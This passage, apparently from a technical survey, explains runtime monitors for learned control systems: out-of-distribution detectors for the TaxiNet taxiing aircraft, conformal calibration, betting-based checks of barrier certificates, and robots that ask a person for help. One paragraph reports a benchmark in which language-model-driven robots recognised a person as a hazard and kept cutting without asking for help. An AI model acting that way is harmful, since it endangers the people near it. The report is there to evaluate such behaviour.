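All these figures apply only if the images in use come from the same distribution as the test images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) has separate tables for bright and dark conditions, and they differ greatly. With the aircraft centred and pointing straight, TaxiNet classified 964 of the bright images correctly but only 499 of the dark ones, and it put 621 of the dark images in the wrong heading bin. A failure probability calculated from one table is a poor estimate for an aircraft operating in the other condition.

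In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) trained their own network for the TaxiNet task on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, and simulated 20 runs. For the first 20 seconds, the weather was clear and the network's estimates were good enough to steer by. Then it started to rain, the estimates immediately got worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

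Their remedy has three parts. The first is an error bound for normal conditions, which requires the heading estimate to be within 7 degrees of the truth and the position estimate within 1.3 metres. Anything worse counts as a perception fault. A looser bound makes the aircraft stop less often but forces it to drive more cautiously all the time.

The second part is an out-of-distribution detector, which measures how much an image differs from the training images. Sinha and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on images from clear mornings reconstructs rainy images badly, so the reconstruction error serves as an anomaly score.

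They set the alarm threshold with a form of conformal prediction. In each calibration run, they recorded the score at the first fault and ignored everything after it, because successive images in a run are too similar to count as independent cases. First faults from separate runs can be treated as independent. Suppose calibration yields 39 faults and the alarm goes off when a score exceeds the third-lowest of the 39. By the ranking argument behind split conformal prediction, the detector then misses a new fault with probability 3/40, or 7.5%.

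The third part is the planner. Braking after an alarm is safe only if the aircraft still has room to stop, and by then the camera can no longer show where the aircraft is. So each second the planner computes two plans that share the same first move. One continues along the runway. The other stops the aircraft on the runway using only its speed sensor, and allows for the largest position error within the bound. If the alarm goes off, the aircraft follows the stopping plan from the previous second. The planner doesn't make a move unless it has a stopping plan for that move.

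In an example from the same paper, a drone has to cross a busy road but must land if its vision fails. With the planner, it slows down before the road and crosses only once it has found a plan that would take it to the far side. A simpler controller, which looks for a landing place only after the failure, lands in the road.

### What the end-to-end guarantee assumes

Sinha and colleagues calibrated the aircraft system on 100 runs and tested it on 900. On average, a third of the runs included one of seven disturbances, such as darkness, rain or snow. The share of faults the detector missed stayed below the theoretical bound at every setting. With the bound at 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80% of those that stopped would have left it if they had continued. Even with the bound at 5%, the detector raised almost no alarms in runs without a fault.

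The guarantee has the form

P(safe for the whole run) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(A + 1) − TV

where δ is the chosen risk tolerance and A is the number of calibration runs with a fault. TV is the total variation distance between the situations at the first fault in calibration and in use, meaning the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any event. It is zero, and the guarantee useful, under these conditions:

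- The calibration runs are independent, and the mix of weather and other surroundings is the same in use.
- During calibration, the aircraft uses the same planner, together with a supervisor that has its true position and triggers the fallback at the first fault.

The guarantee also requires the following:

- The speed sensor is always right, and the aircraft moves as the model predicts, within known limits on disturbances.
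- At the start, a stopping plan exists and there is no alarm.
- An aircraft that has stopped on the runway is safe.

So the calibration data must include rain, even if the network's training data did not. Smoke or a foreign runway with different markings would make the total variation distance larger than zero by an unknown amount, and Sinha and colleagues say that nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions. The model also contains no other traffic, so a stopped aircraft counts as safe even where another is about to land.

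Because A counts only runs with a fault, it is easy to have too little data. If a third of 100 runs have bad weather and each of these produces a fault, A is about 33 and the bound on misses can't go much below 3% unless the alarm is always on. As with the certified regions, the bound is an average, so the misses could cluster in one rare kind of weather.

### Other ways to monitor the input

The guarantee holds for any anomaly score, but a poor score leads to many needless stops. Engineers have several to choose from:

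| Monitor | What raises the score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in feature space | The network's internal representation of the image lies far from those of normal images | Misses changes that the representation does not register |
| Reconstruction error | An autoencoder trained on normal images reproduces the image badly | Can react strongly to harmless changes |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several separately trained networks give different estimates | Networks trained on the same images can share an error |
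| Accumulated test over time | Small signs of trouble add up over many steps | Takes time to reach the alarm level |

Most of the recent comparisons concern learned policies for robot tasks, not aircraft. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tests a feature-distance monitor that groups observations from successful runs into 64 clusters and measures a new observation's distance from the nearest cluster. It also tests STAC, an accumulated score that rises when a policy's planned actions at successive steps are inconsistent. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), a learned score with an alarm threshold that varies during a run outperformed STAC, which used a constant threshold.

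*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines STAC, a monitor that catches erratic movement, with a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is making progress. Each catches failures that the other misses, but if either one can trigger an alarm, their false alarms can add up. The system also detects failures only as they happen, which would be too late for an aircraft at the edge of a runway.

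Some published scores are inflated because failed runs tend to last longer than successful ones. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites a test in which just counting the batches of actions a robot had executed separated failures from successes perfectly. In the same test, a monitor of task progress scored 0.979, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but scored 0.637 when limited to the early part of each run. *ReAP* (2026) uses a measure that rewards early alarms and penalises misses and false alarms, which is closer to what an operator needs.

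### Is an unusual input a dangerous one?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should be judged by how well it discards wrong predictions, not by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. In their experiments, comparing monitors by how well they detected unfamiliar inputs did not identify the one that was best at discarding wrong predictions. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that a network usually gets some of its own training examples wrong. TaxiNet chose the wrong heading bin for 30% of the images in a dataset meant to represent normal use, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would have accepted all of those misclassified images.

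A wrong estimate does not always endanger the aircraft. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) used a grid of about a million states to calculate which starting states lead a TaxiNet aircraft off the runway. Most of the failures that would not have happened with perfect estimates started near the runway's edges. An aircraft there that points away from the centre has little of the runway in view, so its estimates are poor, and it also has the least room for error.

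Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue, by contrast, in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* that unfamiliar inputs can be harmless. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of the resulting movements were very unlike those in training, but the pole stayed up, so a novelty detector would have raised a needless alarm.

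Their own monitor predicts whether the system is about to violate a safety requirement. From the last five states of a vehicle, a trained model predicts the next five, and the monitor calculates the smallest clearance from any obstacle, over and above a required minimum. It raises an alarm if this clearance is less than a margin that allows for prediction error. Split conformal prediction would fix the margin in advance, which is no longer valid when conditions change. Adaptive conformal prediction keeps adjusting it by the rule

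δ_next = δ_now + γ (δ − e)

Here δ is the target error rate, 10% in the tests, and γ is 0.005. e is 1 if the latest checked prediction was too optimistic by more than the margin, and 0 otherwise. A smaller δ_now produces a wider margin. Each error lowers δ_now by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so the margin widens whenever more than one in ten predictions is an error.

Lin and colleagues tested this on a model car that steers through hallways by laser and on a simulated race car in traffic. They also retrained the prediction model on cases where it had made large errors. The table gives results for conditions absent from the original training:

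| Condition | Method | Violations with an alarm | Alarms that were correct | Average warning, in steps (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model car, 5 of 21 laser beams missing | Prediction without a margin | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| | Adaptive margin | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| | Adaptive margin and retraining | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Race car, up to 5 other cars instead of 1 | Prediction without a margin | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
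| | Adaptive margin | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| | Adaptive margin and retraining | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

For the model car, most of the improvement came from retraining, which needs examples from the new condition, so the monitor would have missed 44% of violations on the first encounter with missing beams. For the race car, the adaptive margin alone caught nearly all violations, but 46% of its alarms were false, and retraining only lowered this to 41%.

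The guarantee requires no assumption about how conditions change, an advantage over Sinha and colleagues' method, but it covers only the average over time. After T steps, the expected share of errors is at most 0.1 + 21/T. The model car's runs lasted no more than 200 steps, for which the bound is 20.5%, and the bound takes 2,100 steps to fall to 11%. The errors can also all come at the worst moments. In the tests, the rate at which the vehicles met the safety requirement dropped suddenly at difficult places such as sharp corners.

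This monitor could not simply replace the novelty detector on the taxiing aircraft. Lin and colleagues assume that it receives error-free data on the state of the vehicle and the obstacles, but in the rain the aircraft no longer has an accurate estimate of its position. If TaxiNet's estimates put the aircraft on the centre line while it drifts towards the grass, a monitor that relies on those estimates will predict a safe run. The monitor would need an independent source of position, such as an accurate satellite receiver. The aircraft could also compare the receiver's reading with TaxiNet's estimate to detect a perception fault directly, even if the image looked familiar.

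## A learned safety certificate tested while the system runs

The monitors for the taxiing aircraft check for strange images or an approaching violation. A monitor can also test the safety guarantee itself, by comparing the system's actual movements with what the guarantee implies about them. This requires a guarantee that can be checked at every step, such as a barrier certificate. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) used such certificates to bound the probability that a system ever reaches an unsafe state, without computing the set of states it can reach.

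A barrier certificate is a function B that gives each state a number, roughly a measure of how dangerous the state is. For a system with random disturbances, it must meet three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set.
- From any state x in the safe set, B does not increase on average over the next step, so E[B(x_next) | x] ≤ B(x).

A system that starts at x0 then stays safe for ever with probability at least 1 − B(x0). To see why, we can treat each run as frozen once it leaves the safe set, so that its B stays at 1 or more from then on. The average of B over all possible runs starts at B(x0) and never rises. If 30% of the runs had left by some step, they would contribute at least 0.3 to this average, and the other runs would contribute at least 0 because B is never negative. So B(x0) must have been at least 0.3.

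Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, give an example that can be checked by hand. A number x is safe between −1 and 1 and moves by the rule

x_next = (0.5 + 1.5ξ) x (1 − x²)

where ξ is random and uniform between −1 and 1. Their certificate is B = x². The average of (0.5 + 1.5ξ)² is exactly 1, so the average of B at the next step is x²(1 − x²)², which is never more than x². From x0 = 0.4, the certificate guarantees at least an 84% chance of staying safe. The true chance is 100%, because no step from inside the safe set can take x beyond about 0.77 in either direction. A valid certificate can therefore be very pessimistic.

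### How a learned certificate fails

For more complicated systems, researchers often train a neural network to serve as B. The conditions on B's values are easy to build in: Cao and colleagues use an output layer that produces only positive numbers, and set B to 1 outside the safe set. The condition on B's average change is harder to build in because it depends on how the system moves. Training penalises the network for increases in B, but only at sampled states, and Cao and colleagues estimate the change at each one from a single simulated next state. The trained network may therefore violate the condition at states between the samples.

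This happened with a network trained for a two-dimensional oscillator. At one state B is at most 0.1266, but its average at the next step is at least 0.1328. A certificate can also start out valid and become invalid when the system departs from its model. A certificate computed for another oscillator provably met all three conditions, but after a random push was added to the motion, there was a state where B was 0.1986 and its average at the next step was 0.2032.

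At each step, a monitor observes only one next state, not the average over possible next states. B will sometimes rise by chance even under a valid certificate, so a single increase doesn't prove the certificate invalid. The monitor has to accumulate evidence over many steps.

### Betting against the certificate

At each step, Cao and colleagues' monitor does the following:

1. It computes B at the current state.
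2. It chooses a bet λ, which is zero or more, using only what has already happened in this run.
3. It observes the next state and computes the change in B, called δ.
4. It computes the factor 1 + λδ, which is above 1 if B rose and below 1 if B fell.
5. It multiplies this factor into a running total M, which starts at 1.
6. It raises an alarm if M reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm.

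M is the wealth of a gambler who starts with one coin and keeps betting that B will rise. If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so every bet is fair or unfavourable whatever its size. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, call this testing by betting. M is an e-process, meaning that it is never negative and, if the hypothesis under test is true, averages at most 1 no matter when the observer stops.

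The alarm threshold comes from an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939:

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

A gambler who starts with one coin and never gets a favourable bet has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever holding twenty coins. If many such gamblers play and each stops on reaching twenty, their average final wealth is at most one coin. If more than a twentieth of them reached twenty, those gamblers' coins alone would push the average above one. The same argument, with B in place of M, gives the bound 1 − B(x0).

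Because of the word "ever", Ville's inequality covers all of the monitor's checks together, so the monitor can check M at every step. An ordinary significance test with a 5% error rate is designed for one look at a sample of fixed size. Repeating it after every observation raises the chance of a false positive far above 5%, a problem statisticians have called "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

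With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If M grows by 5% a step, it reaches 19.6 after 61 steps and 20.6 after 62, so the alarm comes at step 62. If M grows by 1% a step, the alarm comes at step 302.

The monitor calculates the bet, λ, from recent changes in B. It divides the sum of these changes by the sum of their squares, giving older steps less weight, and sets λ to zero if the sum of the changes is negative. It also limits λ to 1/B, which keeps M from becoming negative because B cannot fall below zero.

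The limit can also keep the monitor from raising an alarm in time. When B rises, the factor is at most the new B divided by the old B. If B climbs steadily from 0.1 to 1 as the system approaches the edge of the safe set, M can reach at most 10. With α = 0.05, that is too low to raise an alarm before the system leaves the set. M can exceed 10 only if B also falls along the way and the monitor bets little or nothing during those falls.

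### Results with valid and invalid certificates

Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated systems, with α set to 5%. They did 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. For the system with B = x², false alarms occurred in at most 0.9% of runs from any starting state. The oscillator with a valid certificate produced no false alarms.

With the invalid certificates, 82.1% of starting states for the oscillator with the added push and 79.0% for the badly trained network produced alarms more often than a valid certificate would allow. For a simpler monitor that always bets the maximum, the figures were only 18.1% and 24.0%. Its M is B divided by B's starting value, so it loses evidence whenever B falls.

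The monitor also has a patience setting, a, which makes the threshold vary over a run of K steps:

threshold at step t = a^(K − t) / α

When a is above 1, early alarms need stronger evidence. The patient setting in these tests starts the threshold at about 1,100 and lowers it to 20 by the end. This setting reduced the worst false-alarm rate from 0.9% to 0.1%, and the shares of starting states with excess alarms fell slightly, to 79.9% and 78.4%. When a is below 1, the threshold starts low and rises. An impatient setting that starts at 7.4 raises the bound on false alarms from 5% to 13.6%. Cao and colleagues show that some increase is unavoidable, because no threshold that falls below 1/α at any step can keep the false-alarm rate at α for every e-process.

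Ville's inequality does not bound the miss rate. At the patient setting, only 47.3% of runs with the added push and 46.7% of runs with the badly trained network raised an alarm, although both certificates were provably false. The miss rate depends on how fast B drifts upwards and how long the run lasts. For the badly trained network, M typically took about 300 steps to reach 20, and runs of 100 steps produced no alarms. A run without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a certificate is valid.

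### A robot arm with a fault

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on π0.5, a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and a written task into movements. The policy controlled a simulated arm that had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. The team trained one barrier per task on 20 normal runs and some constructed unsafe states. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace.

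They then introduced six faults. Three rotated the arm's horizontal commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees. A fourth combined the 90-degree rotation with a dead zone in which small commands had no effect. The other two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. With ten starting states per task, this gave 180 faulty runs. After an alarm, the robot set its motion command to zero and locked its joints.

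Without the stop, the arm left the workspace in 83 of the 180 runs and completed 12 tasks. With the stop, the results depended on the threshold:

| Threshold (α = 0.1) | Runs with an alarm | Runs that left the workspace | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient, rising from 3.7 to 10 | 137 | 19 | 10 |
| Constant at 10 | 131 | 40 | 10 |
| Patient, falling from 546 to 10 | 63 | 65 | 12 |

The impatient setting prevented 64 of the 83 exits. Its formal bound on false alarms is weak, at 27%, but there were no alarms in the 30 runs without a fault. At least 54 of its 137 alarms came in runs that would have stayed inside the workspace. Stopping those runs did little harm, because a faulty arm seldom finished its task.

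Most of the remaining exits happened too quickly for the monitor to raise an alarm first. Under the 25-newton force in the drawer task, or one of the larger rotations in the bowl task, the arm often exited within 35 to 39 steps, which is less than two seconds. When an alarm came before an exit, it came a median of 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds, earlier. That is ample time to lock a robot's joints, but may be too little for a vehicle that needs several seconds to stop.

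Evaluating B and updating M took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average, less than 1% of the 50 milliseconds between commands. However, the input to B was 134 exact numbers from the simulator, including object positions. A real robot would have to estimate many of these, and an estimation error could create a false rise in B or hide a real one.

Stopping the arm keeps it inside the workspace but doesn't complete the task. Cao and colleagues therefore used data from a few extra runs with each fault to correct the policy's commands. With the corrected policy, the arm completed 101 of the 180 tasks and left the workspace once. However, the corrected policy is a new controller, so it would need new tests.

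### One error budget for many runs

M restarts at 1 in every run, so α limits the chance of a false alarm in a single run. A fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day with α = 0.05 could have 50 false alarms a day on average without breaking the guarantee.

To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 runs to 5%, the operator can divide the 5% equally among the runs. This lowers α to 0.00005 and raises the threshold to 20,000. If M grows by 5% a step, the alarm comes after 203 steps instead of 62, or about ten seconds instead of three at the robot arm's speed. An operator who doesn't know the number of runs in advance can halve α with each run, but by the twentieth run the threshold is about 21 million.

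Another possibility is to carry M over from one run to the next. Ramdas and colleagues explain that the product of evidence from successive experiments is still valid evidence. One budget would then cover the system's whole life, and weak signs of a slow fault could add up across runs. But M can shrink while the certificate holds, and a new fault would then take longer to detect.

### A false certificate and an accident

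The oscillator with the added push never left its safe set, even though nearly half its runs raised an alarm. Those alarms were correct because the certificate was false. Conversely, under a valid certificate with B(x0) equal to 0.16, up to 16% of runs may end outside the safe set, and an alarm would not be warranted in any of them. Cao and colleagues accept this and describe their monitor as a test of the barrier condition, not a predictor of unsafe states.

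Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, built two monitors. One checks the certificate's conditions at each observed state. The other estimates the shortest time in which the system could reach an unsafe state or violate a condition, given a limit on its acceleration. The systems they study have no random disturbances, so one clear violation disproves the certificate and no betting is needed. The paper uses the opposite sign convention, in which B is positive in safe states and must not fall too fast.

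They tested both monitors on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The learned policy kept the drone out of unsafe states 94.0% of the time, but the condition on the change in B held only 45.4% of the time. An alarm that sounded whenever this condition failed would have been on more than half the time, although the drone was in an unsafe state only 6% of the time.

Violations of the certificate were a poor signal for an emergency stop but more useful as training data, because they can reveal a weakness before it leads to a collision. When Yu and colleagues retrained the policy and certificate on the states that the first monitor had flagged, the drone was safe 99.1% of the time and the condition held 90.7% of the time. Retraining only on states where the drone was already unsafe raised its safe time to 96.6%.

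### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

A safety proof may also no longer apply because one of its assumptions is false. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) verify a system under explicit assumptions and use a separate monitor to estimate the probability that each assumption holds. They adjust these estimates on test data so that, for example, an assumption rated at 80% holds about 80% of the time. They then combine the estimates into a single measure of confidence that the proof applies.

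The simplest way to combine the confidence estimates is to multiply them. If the proof needs two assumptions, with estimates of 0.9 and 0.8, the combined confidence is 0.72. This is exact if the assumptions are independent. If they tend to fail together, the product is too low, which is the cautious direction. If they tend to fail at different times, the product is too high, but in this example by at most 0.1 × 0.2, or two percentage points, so errors in the individual estimates are likely to matter more.

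In one test, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. The safety proof assumed that the vehicle's position and heading were in a verified set and that it moved as the model predicted. In a third of the runs, a fin could jam and limit its turns. Ruchkin and colleagues measured how well the monitors of these assumptions separated safe moments from unsafe ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The two monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66 separately, and the product of their outputs scored 0.82. In a second test, with a car that had to climb a hill, the monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67, and the product scored 0.78.

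These monitors predict accidents because the assumptions were chosen well. When the assumptions failed, the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time and the car succeeded only 18% of the time. The oscillator with the added push stayed safe every time even though the certificate failed.

The combined confidence is an estimate, and no guarantee like Ville's inequality limits its false alarms. The product was off by 11 percentage points on average for the underwater vehicle and 13 for the car, and in its worst range it overstated the chance of safety by about 18 points in both cases. Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on such errors, but only for two assumptions and under independence conditions that are hard to check.

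### Re-verifying the certificate around the current state

Betting detects a false certificate only after the system has passed through states where B violates the certificate's conditions. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, instead check the states just ahead of the system. A full proof must cover the whole state space, most of which the system never visits. A grid with a hundred points along each of six state variables has 10^12 points, whereas checking a single path might require about a hundred.

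The system's future path is unknown, so the monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a set time, given the limits on its controls. If this region contains no unsafe state, no further check is needed. If it does, the monitor searches between the current state and the unsafe one for the boundary where B is zero. It checks the certificate there, then extends the check to neighbouring parts of the boundary. This is fast because B is a ReLU network, so the conditions reduce to linear inequalities within each small piece of the state space. If a check fails, the monitor triggers the fallback.

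The monitor guarantees a warning before the system reaches a state where the certificate fails, provided the predicted region contains the system's path and the check on that region is correct. Each check must also finish before the next observation and look far enough ahead to cover two observation intervals plus the time the fallback needs.

Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a simulated satellite that approaches another while staying within its line of sight. A conventional verification tool took 50 seconds to prove the smallest certificate network correct, but did not finish within two hours on a network with eight layers of 16 units. The run-time monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step for every network, well within the 100 milliseconds between commands.

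For the eight-layer network that the conventional tool could not settle, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it predicted 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it predicted 20 seconds ahead. Predicting further ahead gives more warning, but the predicted region also grows to include states the satellite will never reach, so more of the alarms may be needless. Near the boundary of the certified region, the monitor has more pieces to check and the fallback has less time to act.

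This method needs a model of the dynamics, unlike Cao and colleagues' betting monitor. If a thruster is stronger than the model assumes, the satellite can leave the predicted region and the guarantee no longer holds. The betting monitor uses only observed states, so it could still detect the fault if B began to drift upwards, but only after enough steps to accumulate evidence.

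## Robots that call a person when they are unsure

An automatic fallback can brake a vehicle or lock a robot's joints, but it can't work out which of two bowls someone wanted in the microwave. A person can answer that, usually within seconds, and a kitchen robot can safely wait. The robot should ask often enough to avoid mistakes, but not so often that it saves nobody any work. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses calibration to decide when to ask and guarantees a success rate that the user chooses. Several later systems build on it.

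### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

In KnowNo, a large language model plans the robot's actions. Suppose the instruction is to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The software goes through these steps:

1. It gives the model a text description of the scene, and the model writes four possible actions.
2. It adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and labels the options A to E.
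3. It asks the model which option is correct and records the probability that the model assigns to each letter.
4. It keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
5. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot asks a person, who picks the correct option or halts the robot if that option is missing.

The model outputs a single letter because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. When Ren and colleagues scored full sentences, the robot asked for help in every task in one simulated set, compared with 79% of tasks when they scored single letters.

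The threshold is a conformal quantile calculated from 400 randomly drawn scenarios. In each scenario, the correct option was labelled and the model's probability for it was recorded. A guaranteed success rate of 85% at 99% confidence requires that the correct option fall below the threshold in at most 43 of the 400 scenarios, or 10.75%. This limit is stricter than the permitted 15% failure rate to allow for an unrepresentative sample.

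If the set contains the correct option, the robot either takes it because it is the only one or asks the helper, who picks it. The robot therefore chooses wrongly only when the set leaves out the correct option, which happens with probability at most ε. This bound holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, but the robot will then ask for help more often.

The bound holds on average over scenarios. In one test, the robot was told to put a soda in the drawer, and KnowNo kept only an option with the top drawer, although the instruction fitted the middle drawer equally well. The person happened to mean the top one. If someone always meant the middle drawer, the robot would choose the wrong drawer every time without asking.

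### From one step to a whole task

If the failure rate is bounded at 5% for each step separately, a ten-step task could fail up to half the time. The steps are also not independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole task as one case. For each calibration task, they record the lowest probability the model assigned to the correct action at any step, and set the threshold from these values.

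In a new task, if the lowest value reaches the threshold, all the others do too, so the correct action is in the set at every step. A single ε therefore applies to the whole task. The calibration data contain only sequences in which every earlier action was correct, but the guarantee still holds because a task with a wrong action already counts as a failure.

The tasks themselves must still be interchangeable with those in the calibration set. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) calls this assumption less plausible in sequential settings. If a household gives its robot the same few vague instructions every day, those instructions are not a random sample of the 400 scenarios.

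### Success rates and requests for help

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's preferences, and on a mobile robot that fetched, stored and threw away things in an office kitchen:

| Test | Target success rate | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Tasks with a request for help | Completed tasks if the robot never asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 38% |
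| Kitchen, one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 51% |

The plans met both targets, but in the kitchen the robot completed fewer tasks than the target because it carried out only about 86% of its actions successfully. Multiplying this by the plan success rate of 87% gives 75%, close to the observed task completion rate of 76%. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot can perform it and that the text description of the scene is right.

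In simulated tasks with a target of 85%, the robot needed help 18% of the time when the instruction used an odd name for an object, 69% when the position was vague and 79% when the number of objects was vague. With GPT-3.5, an older model that favoured options D and E whatever they contained, help requests rose to 86% of kitchen tasks, but 87% of the plans were still correct. A weaker model takes up more of the helper's time, but the guarantee still holds.

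If a kitchen task takes two minutes and each answer takes 15 seconds, 12 robots that request help in 67% of tasks would keep one person fully occupied. A stricter target would raise the load. 400 scenarios are also too few to establish an ε below about 1.1% at 99% confidence, even if the correct option reaches the threshold in all of them.

Later systems try to ask fewer questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller prediction sets, then calibrates it in the usual way. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), a team of robots first replans in a different order and calls a person only if it is still unsure. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) sets one bound on wrong actions and another on requests for help. A company can use the second bound to plan staffing,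 but only if the calibration finds settings that meet both.

### If the helper makes mistakes

Ren and colleagues assume that the helper "faithfully provides help", and in the sorting test they simulated a person with fixed likes and dislikes. A real helper has to meet several conditions:

- The helper must be available and willing. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that estimates how likely a person is to help. After two refusals, its estimate fell to 5%. It then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%.
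- The helper must have enough information. A remote helper who reads "plastic bowl" can't tell that the object detector has mislabelled a metal one.
- The helper must have enough time, which is easy to arrange for a robot at a kitchen counter but not for a drone in flight.
- The helper must choose correctly. In tasks with several steps and several acceptable answers, the proof even requires the helper to choose the acceptable option that the model ranked highest.

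Suppose the helper gives a wrong answer to 5% of requests. Each wrong answer can turn a success into a failure, so the guarantee becomes

P(success) ≥ 1 − ε − 0.05 h

where h is the average number of requests per task. In the kitchen, with ε = 0.15 and h = 0.67, the guaranteed success rate for plans drops from 85% to 81.7%. If the robot asked in every task, it would be 80%.

The guarantee drops more for longer tasks. The food-sorting robot asked for help at 58% of steps, or about 1.7 times per task if each of the three items takes one step. Its guarantee drops from 75% to about 66%. In a task with ten requests, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 40% if the errors are independent, so the guarantee drops to 35%.

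Engineers can compensate for the helper's mistakes by calibrating to a smaller ε. With ε = 0.10, a single-step robot would keep its 85% guarantee even if it asked every time and the helper erred 5% of the time. But a smaller ε makes the robot ask more questions, and *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) warns that too many requests overload the operator, which could raise the error rate. Someone also has to measure that rate. By the zero-failure formula, it takes 59 correct answers in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that a helper errs at most 5% of the time.

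An alternative is to let the language model decide when to ask. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) includes a fruit-cutting task in which the robot could call for help. In all 100 runs, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 72B each identified a person as the hazard and cut anyway, without calling for help. GPT-4o did the same in 12 of 100 runs. KnowNo avoids this problem by applying a fixed rule to the model's probabilities.

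### Monitors that stop a learned policy

A policy that sends movements straight to a robot's joints has no list of options to show a person, so a monitor has to detect that the run is going wrong, stop the robot and call someone. Christopher Agia's *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* presents one such monitor, Sentinel, which combines STAC with a vision-language model.

The policy plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap in time. A policy may have several good ways to do a task, so two plans can differ by chance. STAC therefore samples many plans at each step, measures how much their distribution has changed over the overlap and adds up these changes during the run. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs.

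The vision-language model (GPT-4o in most of the tests) is meant to detect when a robot stalls, or moves smoothly but puts an object in the wrong place. It receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task and the time limit.

| Task | Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated robots close a box | STAC | 99% | 6% | 14.7 s |
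| | Video model | 77% | 9% | 21.0 s |
| | Both | 100% | 13% | 14.3 s |
| A real robot pushes a chair | STAC | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| | Video model | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| | Both | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

The times are measured from the start of the task, and the box times come from runs with unfamiliar box sizes. In most of the failures in those runs, the robot behaved erratically. In other tests, where the robots mainly stalled or drifted, STAC alone caught only 44% of failures, and the two detectors together caught 93%. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow for one about to hit something.

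The chair test had only ten failures. The monitor caught all ten, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The threshold also came from only ten successful runs. Using the highest of their ten scores as the threshold can limit false alarms to 1 in 11, or 9%, but not to 5%.

STAC is calibrated only on successful runs, so its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. Newer monitors often have the same limitation. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) lets the threshold vary during a run, but its guarantee also applies only to successful runs.

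### A bound on missed alerts

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) calibrate on dangerous cases instead, much as Sinha and colleagues calibrated the taxiing aircraft's detector on perception faults. Each case has a predicted safety score, such as the expected distance to the nearest car, and a low score triggers an alert. With the alert threshold set at the highest score among 19 dangerous cases, a new dangerous case has a 5% chance of going without an alert, by the same ranking argument.

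The zero-failure bound would need 59 dangerous cases, all caught, to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%. Luo and colleagues need only 19 because their 5%, like other split conformal rates, is an average over possible calibration sets. About 1 in 20 sets of that size gives a true miss rate above 14.6%.

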